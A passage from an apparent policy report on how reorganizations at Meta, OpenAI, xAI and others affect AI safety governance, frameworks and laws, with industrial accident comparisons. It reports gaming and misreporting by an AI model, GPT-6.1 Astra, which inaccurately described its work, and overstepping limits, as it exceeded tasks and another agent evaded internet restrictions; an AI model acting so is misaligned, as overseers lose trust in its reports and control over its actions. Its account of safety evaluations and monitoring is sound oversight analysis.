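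Wang, chief AI officer since June 2025, still held the post on November 23, 2026, when The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reported his call for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced AI. Meta's framework and April report mention a Director of Alignment and Risk but do not name the person, so outsiders cannot tell whether more than one person has held that post since April.

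Meta continued to reorganize around both officers. In January 2026, it created Meta Compute to plan, manage and allocate its computing capacity, according to News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026). Meta Compute's leaders were Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure, Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, and Daniel Gross, a vice president of product. Three months later, the framework made Wang responsible for giving the safety team enough computing power. If Meta Compute decides how much his laboratory receives, Wang may have to ask it for the capacity he has promised.

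On November 11, Janardhan told staff that he would hand over infrastructure to Dave Brown, who had joined from Amazon that year. He plans to stay through the first quarter of 2027 to help with the transition and advise Meta Compute on technical work. This gives Brown several months to ask him about anything missing from the files, including any informal agreement on computing power for safety tests.

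No one has yet replaced Wang under the new framework. Meta has not named a deputy in the framework or said who would approve models while his post was vacant. If he left during a review, the word "or" might allow the Director to approve the release alone, although the other rule would still require a chief AI officer's signature.

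## What happened when OpenAI placed its safety teams under research?

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, left the company. The change raised the same concern as Meta's framework, which puts the Director of Alignment and Risk under the man who builds the models. Yet less than three months later, OpenAI shelved a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend and stays within its instructions. It is not clear who made that decision.

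### Three teams that closed earlier

*OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) reports that OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety in 2023 and divided the work among three teams. Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Preparedness would assess models for dangers, and Superalignment would study how to align AI more intelligent than people. Safety Systems is the only one of the three whose survival is undisputed.

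OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who ran it, resigned that week and complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. In October, OpenAI also closed its AGI readiness team, which had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, later said other teams were doing some of the two teams' research, which suggests that the rest had stopped.

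Many of the researchers had also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He thought they had given up one by one rather than left together. His figures are estimates, and they don't show how many of the researchers who left were replaced.

The seven-member mission alignment team was responsible for promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven had moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the transfers. Achiam announced his departure in July, after about five months in the new post. It is unclear whether anyone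 took over the team's task.

None of these three teams is known to have had the authority to delay a release. OpenAI probably lost knowledge and some internal critics when it closed them, but the closures did not obviously change who approved models. Preparedness differs because its tests bear directly on whether OpenAI can release a model.

### The new reporting line

Chen announced the July change in a memo seen by Zeff, who broke the news of Heidecke's departure in Wired. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

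The safety teams may have come under research some months before July. Intelligibberish's blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* cites a report in The Information that chief executive Sam Altman had stopped overseeing safety directly by early April and handed it to Chen. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) also describes July as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. If the teams were already under research, the July change mainly added a level of management. A warning from Jain now officially passes through Glaese and Chen before it reaches Altman, although she can presumably write to him herself.

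The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's main review body, may have lost its chair that same month. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI put "all governance" of safety under this group in spring 2025, with Sandhini Agarwal as chair. Axios reports that she left OpenAI in July 2026. She may have given up the chair earlier, and it is not clear who holds it now. In August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

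### Chen's argument and the objection

Chen responded to faster training and shorter release cycles by giving safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions. Suppose an evaluator notices in the third week of training that a model claims to have checked its work when it hasn't. If she works with the people training it, they can change how they reward its answers and test it again a few days later. By the week before launch, the company has spent most of the money and may have announced a date.

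*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* objects that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, whose organization develops the models. This means the people whose work needs reviewing manage the reviewers.

Glaese's background both weakens and strengthens this objection. As a former head of alignment, she should understand a worrying test result better than a product manager would. But OpenAI's alignment team helps train the models, so a finding that a model deceives its users may also reflect on the work of people she led. She might welcome it as useful research, or be quicker than an outsider to think of reasons the test was unfair.

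Heidecke had already been responsible for both improving models and judging them. According to Stan, his work covered alignment and methods of rewarding models during training, as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. What changed in July was that he left and his successor's manager also runs research.

Chen and his critics could both be right, because evaluators can gain influence during training and still become less able to refuse a release afterward. Chen's argument supports giving safety staff early access to models, but they don't need the same boss as the model builders to get it. OpenAI could have guaranteed that access and let someone outside research decide the safety staff's pay and promotions. Under Google's plan, by contrast, its responsibility team gained distance from the developers but may lose access to their work.

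### Is there still a Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company called this "streamlining". OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July, but the attack began before the reported disbanding, so the disbanding cannot have caused it.

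OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". TNW, which had published the story without asking OpenAI for comment, added the denial the next day. It noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work, and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

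According to both accounts, OpenAI divides the work by subject, with a senior person in charge of each. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost their job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team.

Both descriptions could fit the same arrangement. Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Self-improvement is one of the three subjects OpenAI listed. If Scandinaro now leads only that subject and the other specialists sit in other teams, the Financial Times could reasonably say that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI could also reasonably deny this if the specialists still meet, share a budget or use the Preparedness name. Neither account makes these details clear.

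Who combines the results matters more for a release decision than the name does. If a model is moderately good at both biology and hacking, each specialist might find it just below the threshold for their own subject, and neither would ask whether a criminal could use the model to steal a dangerous gene sequence and then work out how to use the sequence. Somebody has to look for such combinations and make sure "high" means about the same in each subject.

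Jain is the obvious person to do this because all the subject leaders report to her, and OpenAI's denial is reassuring on this point. But she is also responsible for the rest of safety systems, including the guardrails on models already in use. A separate head of Preparedness could give the combined dangers full attention.

It is also unclear how secure her own position was. In July she was interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one, but in August the spokesperson left out "interim". OpenAI may have given her the permanent job, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title. An interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid quarrels with the executives who will fill it.

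### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI twice stopped training runs within two months of the July change, which would be unlikely if research leaders always put their schedule first.

In August, OpenAI paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and held off on a larger run for a later model until new safeguards were in place. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi. He also said that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems. In September, the company again paused training of some of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* and a related headline on the same page.

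These pauses delayed the research organization's work, so they are some evidence against the idea that it ignores safety. They are weaker evidence of the safety staff's power, because Altman explained the August pause himself and may have ordered it over the researchers' objections, and OpenAI was under public scrutiny after the summer's incidents. The need for a second pause suggests that the safeguards added in August had not solved the problem.

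OpenAI's own rules may also have required the first pause. In its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). In early August, OpenAI was already slowing Astra over its cyber capabilities. If it paused training because of that rule, the rule still applied after the reorganization, which is good news. But the pause would not show that Jain's staff could win an argument about a model below the critical level, where the framework leaves more to judgment.

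Pausing training is also different from deciding on a release, because a company can stop a training run that is going badly to protect its own computers and still be in a hurry to sell the finished model.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its software for programmers. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less help from people. On September 28, shortly before its developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

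Internal tests had found more deceptive behavior in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back. NDTV Profit adds that it tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks. A New York Times account cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also attributes the decision not to release the model to its failure to meet safety standards.

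Explaining the decision publicly, Jain said the model had improved in some ways and gave up less often when a task became hard, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done. She said that safety and alignment involved a trade-off, and that OpenAI set a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

This is the best evidence for the new structure. The tests still took place after the reorganization, they produced an unwelcome result, and OpenAI acted on it before the launch. The model was not released, which is evidence against the view that evaluators under research could never stop an important model.

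A single stopped release can rule out the claim that safety staff are powerless, but it is much weaker evidence that the structure is sound, because they may still stop too few models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sound structure would stop a model like this nine times out of ten, and a structure that favors launches would stop it six times out of ten because the fault is so visible. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would then raise the chance that the structure is sound from 50% to 60%.

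Even a company eager to launch might have stopped this launch, for several reasons. Businesses want to know what work an AI agent has done, just as they do with a contractor, so a model that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a safety risk. OpenAI also made the decision in the same month that Altman joined other executives in calling for slower development. Because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, another scandal could have been very expensive.

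The result might also have been the same under Heidecke. Zeff reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the week Heidecke announced his departure, although the company had found that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been considerably worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standards in between. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it had strengthened its alignment requirements since the July incident, which supports the second explanation. The incident and the reorganization happened within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell which made OpenAI more cautious.

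A tougher test would be a danger that ordinary customers would never notice, such as a model's unusual skill in designing viruses, at a time when a competitor had just released a better model and the press was busy with something else. If Jain's staff could hold back a launch then, that would be much stronger evidence of their power.

### Who made the decision?

Jain's public role in explaining the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that she had a strong say in it, but doesn't show that she had the right to make it. Glaese, Chen or Altman may have decided on her advice, or she may have recommended the stop and everyone agreed.

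In November, OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and wants stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. These changes come close to giving safety the earlier role that Chen promised, although OpenAI presents them as a response to the July incident rather than a result of the reorganization.

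The passage on authority is vaguer. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the group has to review every important model and whether it can block one. OpenAI also does not say who makes these determinations, so nobody outside the company can check whether the July change transferred that authority.

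Even the status of GPT-6.1 Astra is a little uncertain. News reports describe the release as canceled, but OpenAI wrote in November about "holding back" such models when it needs more time to meet its standards. If OpenAI later releases an improved version, the evidence it publishes about the deception tests will matter more than the original announcement. A large improvement on the same tests would suggest that the safety staff had insisted on a real fix.

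### Criticism from inside and checks from outside

The shelved release did not satisfy everyone who worked on safety. David Robinson resigned in October after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

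Chen had treated the faster pace as something safety work must adapt to, while Robinson saw it as part of the danger. Putting safety under research can help evaluators use their time better, but it doesn't give them more time. Robinson complained mainly about OpenAI's culture, which he said relied on optimism that staff can solve problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. A different reporting line would not necessarily change that culture. When Robinson left, OpenAI also lost someone who knew how it had documented a dozen launches.

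Three other safety researchers lost their jobs that autumn. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*) that Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. The three dispute this. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that might be harder to understand and control, and they say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

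A company has to protect its secrets, and the public evidence is not enough to show whose account is right. Either way, colleagues may now hesitate to discuss a worry with an outside researcher, so it is more important that staff have an approved way to raise concerns beyond Glaese and Chen.

Outside evaluators could provide part of this. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether selected models, some unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

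Unlike Jain's staff, these evaluators do not depend on OpenAI's research executives for promotion. They can also see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, including early versions of models, source code and training data. This partly answers the objection to the July change. But OpenAI still chooses which evaluators to admit, and METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share from an earlier pilot. The announced agreements provide for access and public reports but do not mention a right to delay a launch.

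## Do safety frameworks and laws still bind a company after it reorganizes?

A company's safety framework still applies after the company reorganizes, and since January 2026 California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own frameworks. But a company can rewrite its framework at any time. Neither California's law nor the European Union's code of practice requires a company to assess whether a reorganization is safe.

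### Who owes the promises after each kind of change

In most of the reorganizations since 2023, teams moved while the legal entity stayed the same. When OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026, for example, the company's obligations did not change. The danger is that a reorganization can leave nobody responsible for meeting them. If a company promises in its safety framework to run new biological tests every six months and then breaks up the team that ran them, the tests may stop, and outsiders may not find out until long after one is overdue.

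When a company changes its legal form, for instance from a limited liability company to a corporation, its contracts, debts and legal duties normally carry over. But its board and the interests its directors must serve may change.

When one company buys another, whether the buyer takes on the acquired company's safety obligations depends on how the deal is structured. It usually does if it absorbs the company, but not if it keeps the company as a subsidiary. If the buyer takes only the models and hires the staff, the safety framework can remain with a company that no longer builds anything. The buyer would then need its own framework if the law applies to the buyer.

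| Change | Who owes the promises? | Against whom can authorities enforce them? | Who can rewrite them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams move within one legal entity | The same company | The same company | Its leaders, as before |
| The entity changes its legal form | Normally the converted company | The converted company | Its leaders, unless a charter or a condition of the change prevents it |
| A buyer keeps the entity as a subsidiary | The subsidiary | Normally only the subsidiary | The subsidiary's leaders, whom the buyer can replace |
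| A buyer absorbs the entity | The surviving company | The surviving company | The surviving company's leaders |

A company can change its safety framework under the framework's own terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that all twelve company frameworks it compares provide for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting the development of a model.

### What the California law and the EU code require

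California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The words "comply with" make a company's own promises legally binding. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation remains unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

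The law requires a framework to cover capability thresholds and internal governance, among other subjects, but it leaves most of the content to the company, which sets the thresholds and designs the governance. As a result, the same action can break the law at one company and not at another. If Meta released a model without its chief AI officer's approval, it would violate its 2026 framework. Google could not violate version 3.0 of its framework in this way, because that version no longer named the company's councils. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague about who makes decisions.

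Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter goes further than SB 53 on responsibility by requiring signatories to define who oversees, manages and checks the most serious risks at each level of the organization. The company still chooses these people and can reassign them.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that both sets of rules also cover revisions. Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU code must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

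The California notice can come too late to affect a launch. A company could change who approves its models on the first of the month, release a model on the tenth and publish its reasons on the thirtieth. The EU deadline is much shorter, but that notice goes to the regulator.

Above all, these notices depend on a change to the text. Meta would have to edit or violate its framework if it abolished the post of Director of Alignment and Risk, but Google could have dissolved its councils under version 3.0 of its framework without editing the document. A yearly review might reveal such a gap months later.

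California's SB 53 has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has SB 315. A duty to assess reorganizations would depart from the California model, which trusts companies to design their own safety practices and has the government verify their claims.

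On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that it also covers a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so a signatory that later dissolved such a committee would not break any law merely by departing from the accord.

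### OpenAI's change of corporate form

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review executives' safety decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave this arrangement 90%, which tied for their highest score on board oversight. They gave OpenAI only 50% for having people who can challenge management, because the framework lets the company's leaders make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group.

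In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit foundation controls the corporation. OpenAI did not rewrite its Preparedness Framework when it reorganized. Zhu, who collected frameworks until September 2026, lists no version later than April 2025, although OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The Preparedness Framework's written promise of board oversight therefore remained after the reorganization.

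This promise depends on a particular board, so a restructuring can affect it. When a restructuring replaces the board or adds a second one, the safety committee can lose its power even if it still exists, unless it has a definite place in the new structure, members who are independent of the executives, and access to test results.

A safety framework gives such a committee weak protection because the company can revise it. A corporate charter gives stronger protection because changing it takes a formal vote. A condition agreed with a state's attorney general can be stronger still if the state can sue when the company breaks it. Unlike a framework, neither depends on the continued goodwill of the executives the committee oversees.

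The change in corporate form probably affected daily testing less than the new reporting line of July 2026 did. Evaluators do not normally deal with the board, but the board matters when an evaluator and the chief executive disagree about a launch and someone above both has to decide.

### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, in a $33 billion deal. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and the combined company was valued at $1.25 trillion (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *SpaceX combines with xAI at a $1.25-trillion valuation*). The combined company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk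 rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

xAI's legal structure has changed less than its name. SpaceX kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary, according to a Reuters report relayed in Teslarati's *SpaceX's xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm's length*. The reasons were largely financial. SpaceX did not have to repay xAI's debts, which included at least $12 billion inherited from X, and bondholders could not demand immediate repayment. The structure also keeps xAI's legal liabilities separate from SpaceX.

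xAI (2026) calls itself "xAI LLC" in the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026. That company, rather than SpaceX, is therefore most likely the regulated developer in California, as long as it trains the models. The new brand name, SpaceXAI, does not change this, but anyone looking for its promises has to know to look under xAI. If SpaceX moved the staff who build the models into the parent company, it would again be unclear which company is the developer.

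SpaceX, which did not make the promises itself, can meanwhile set its subsidiary's budget and replace its managers, who can rewrite the framework. A fine is unlikely to restrain either company. The Los Angeles Times reported that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned. At that rate, it would lose as much as the maximum fine for one violation in about 43 minutes.

xAI's framework also changed a good deal over this period. Zhu compared five successive versions and counted the changes that affected what xAI had promised.

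| Revision of xAI's framework | Promises weakened, removed or moved | Promises strengthened | Promises added | Combination during this period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 10 to February 20, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | With X |
| August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | None |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | With SpaceX |

Both combinations took place in the periods with the most changes, but this is weak evidence that the combinations caused them. The February versions were drafts, so xAI had good reason to rewrite them anyway. SB 53 took effect just before the SpaceX deal, and in the June version xAI adopted the EU code's term "systemic risk". The two periods were also longer than the others, at about six months each.

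In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. xAI released that model in July without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

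In the December 2025 version of its safety framework, xAI (2025) declared that it complied with SB 53. That version still allowed xAI to release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026, the company replaced this modest limit with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable.

Zhu found no published explanation for any of the four revisions, and SB 53 was in force for only the last one. The lack of an explanation for that revision does not prove a violation. xAI may have published its reasons somewhere Zhu did not find them, or it may argue that the changes were not "material", a term the law does not define. But 44 changes, including the loss of a release criterion, would be hard to dismiss as minor.

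### How much do other companies disclose?

Most companies explain their revisions, but their explanations leave out a great deal. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers, along with their changelogs and announcements, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, how binding it was, who had to act, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

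The eight revisions that came with an explanation made 392 material changes. For 252 of these (64%), the company did not make clear what had happened to the commitment. It mentioned the relevant part of the framework in 134 of those cases and did not mention the other 118 changes at all. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In 2025 it reduced this to an optional clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

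Readers could not identify 78% of the 67 changes to governance commitments from the companies' explanations, the highest share of any category. Governance commitments are the ones a reorganization is most likely to affect, since they include who approves a model and who oversees the process. However, the sample is small, and Zhu did not test whether governance really differs from the other categories. Companies did not mention 36% of the governance changes at all, and that share was higher in two other categories.

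Google's removal of its councils' names belongs to this group. In the same revision, Google weakened or removed 17 commitments, and its announcement did not fully identify any of them.

Across all twelve revisions, companies weakened, removed or moved 75% of the existing commitments they changed. Readers could not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The difference almost disappears if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Companies seem to mention the area where they loosened a commitment without saying that they loosened it.

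Companies may leave some changes out of their changelogs by accident. The people who write a changelog know which changes they intended and can overlook the others, especially if their team has just inherited the framework from another department. But accidental omissions would not explain why companies describe changes that strengthen their frameworks more clearly than changes that weaken them.

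Companies also replace framework files without changing the version number. Zhu found that Meta had done this by March 28, 2025, making two material changes, although its changelog lists no revision between February 2025 and April 2026. One change narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that matched existing frontier models without exceeding them. Meta made both changes before it split its AI organization in May, so the split cannot explain them.

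The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. Language models did all the independent checks, and their classifications often differed from Zhu's on what counted as a full announcement. The study also has no comparison with other industries. Still, anyone relying on the companies' explanations to learn who approves their models would probably have missed many of the changes.

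### Frameworks that do not say who decides

A reader can notice a change of decision-maker only if the framework named the original one. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework combining the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%.

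The median governance score was 20%, but the best existing answers combined would score 75%, a wider gap than in any other area. AI companies can copy governance practices from banks and power plants, whereas nobody yet has a good method for measuring some of the risks of AI. The field's youth is therefore a weaker excuse for low governance scores.

Companies describe their rules for a release better than they describe who applies them. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, but eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Anthropic scored highest for governance, at 49%, partly because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant training and release decisions. OpenAI scored 35%, xAI 16%,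 Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

Meta's score is out of date because it applies to the company's first framework, from before Meta named two officers. Google's score applies to the version that dropped its councils. The study assessed documents rather than what companies do, so Google may have a strict internal procedure that it chose not to describe. The scores also involve judgment, and the researchers' organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall. Even so, a low governance score is a reasonable sign that outsiders will have trouble checking whether the people who approve models are still there after a reorganization.

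### The case for letting companies revise their frameworks

Companies need to be able to change their frameworks, because much of what they write today will turn out to be wrong. A test may prove too easy to be useful, and having to keep running it leaves fewer people for better tests. A threshold may trigger expensive protections for a model that poses little danger. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies, and Stelling and colleagues accept that companies may weaken a commitment because they have learned it was badly designed.

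Strict limits on revision could also lead companies to promise less. A company that expected to be unable to change its commitments would make fewer precise ones, and would be especially reluctant to name an officer who might leave next year. Revisions can also strengthen a framework. In April 2026, Google strengthened ten commitments, added eleven and weakened or removed six. Meta added 57 commitments in the revision that named its two officers.

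These are good arguments for letting companies change their frameworks, but not for leaving changes out of the explanation. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. The simplest tool is a redline, a copy of the document that marks each addition and deletion, and a word processor can produce one in minutes. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for its largest, in February 2026. It explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, but readers could not identify 58 of the 86 material changes from that explanation. A redline does not show which changes are important, however, because it marks the removal of a veto the same way as a corrected comma.

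The timing of a revision needs a separate rule, because a company can change its thresholds just before a release, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Regulators could let companies revise their frameworks at any time but require them to judge each model by the version in force when its tests began, unless the new version is stricter. Similarly, if a reorganization removed someone whose approval a model needed, regulators could require the company to name a successor before releasing the model.

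## Why do high-hazard industries treat a reorganization as a hazard?

Operators of nuclear sites in the United Kingdom must assess whether a reorganization is safe, which AI companies do not have to do. The nuclear regulator can order an operator to halt a reorganization that has already begun. British chemical plants, offshore oil platforms and railways work under looser rules based on the same idea.

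High-hazard industries treat a reorganization as a hazard because they regard people, like equipment, as part of a plant's protection against accidents. Abolishing the job of watching a pressure gauge may remove a protection as important as a safety valve, which an engineer normally can't replace without first showing that the new one will work. Yet companies often examined organizational changes less thoroughly than changes to equipment, according to *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, guidance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 2003.

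Accident inquiries drew attention to the risks of reorganizing. At Tokaimura in Japan, a uranium processing company restructured a year before a nuclear accident in 1999. Tait and Whitehead (2017), in *Organisational Change Management*, report that the restructuring gave one crew more work and introduced night shifts, and that the crew then lost its most experienced member to ill health. Under pressure to finish quickly, the remaining workers poured uranium solution straight into a tank, bypassing equipment meant to prevent a nuclear chain reaction. Three of them developed acute radiation sickness.

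### The fire at Hickson and Welch

Hickson and Welch made organic chemicals at a factory in Castleford, in northern England. Until August 1991, plant managers ran small production teams there and reported to area managers. The company then abolished the post of plant manager and had senior operators coordinate production as team leaders. The area managers also took over maintenance from a separate department.

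One area manager was now responsible for more than 70 people. Several area managers complained to senior management, and area managers were missing their targets for planned inspections, reportedly for lack of time. The new system of team leaders started on September 7, 1992, in the part of the factory where the fire later broke out.

Two weeks later, staff set out to clean a tank that nobody had opened for cleaning in 30 years. It held a layer of sludge about 34 centimeters deep, which could heat itself uncontrollably once warm enough. The area manager mistook the sludge for stable tar and had it softened with steam, advising that the temperature should stay below 90°C. But the thermometer was above the sludge and measured only the air. Nobody analyzed a sample. At about 1:20 p.m. a jet of flame shot out of the tank, cut through a control building and hit an office block. Five people died,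 according to HSE's *The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994).

HSE found that inexperience and overwork both contributed to the accident. The team leader who issued the work permits had not worked on this plant in ten years, and had received refresher training on the permit system but not on the plant. None of the permits mentioned raking out the sludge. The area manager was busy with several other problems and one of his assistants was on holiday, so the new team leaders took on most of the responsibility for the job. HSE concluded that companies restructuring their management should assess the effect on workload and make sure key staff have "adequate resources, including time and cover".

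Mike Lynch was due to move into the office that the fire destroyed. In *Failure to manage organisational change*, he lists lack of sleep, with a newborn baby at home, among the factors that affected his performance. A company that assesses a reorganization only by counting posts would miss such a factor.

The restructuring was one cause among several. The company had left the tank uncleaned for decades under the old structure, and had not revised its operating procedures after changing the process in 1988. The area manager had over 30 years' experience at the factory and had once managed this plant. HSE devoted one of its nine lessons to restructuring, but HSE's main conclusion was that a thorough assessment of the cleaning job would have prevented the accident. A plant manager with fewer duties might have asked for that assessment, but might also have made the same mistake about the tar.

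### The Nimrod and "organisational trauma"

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, investigated the wider causes and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. In *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) explained that the technical cause was leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe, but he thought the deeper causes were organizational.

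The chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* argues that the Ministry of Defence went through eight years of "deep organisational trauma", a series of cuts and reorganizations that weakened its system for keeping aircraft safe to fly and drew attention away from it. The trauma began with the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, a government plan to modernize the armed forces and save money.

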